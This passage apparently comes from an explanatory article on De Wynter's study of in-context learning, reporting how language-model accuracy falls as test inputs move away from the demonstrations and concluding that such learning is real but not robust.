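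Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations. The decline was nearly three times as steep with chain-of-thought prompts as with any other kind, even though chain-of-thought prompts gave the best results on four of the nine tasks. A method that copies labels from similar demonstrations should lose accuracy as queries move away from all the demonstrations, because the copied labels become less useful. A model that had identified the exact rule should stay accurate unless the unfamiliar inputs were also harder to process. The two-mode model could predict either result, depending on whether the new inputs suggest another group of tasks.

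De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning but not a robust one. The standard is demanding because it requires low error on any distribution of test inputs, while the usual definition in learning theory requires it only on the distribution the examples came from. The study also excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks but to remain sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.
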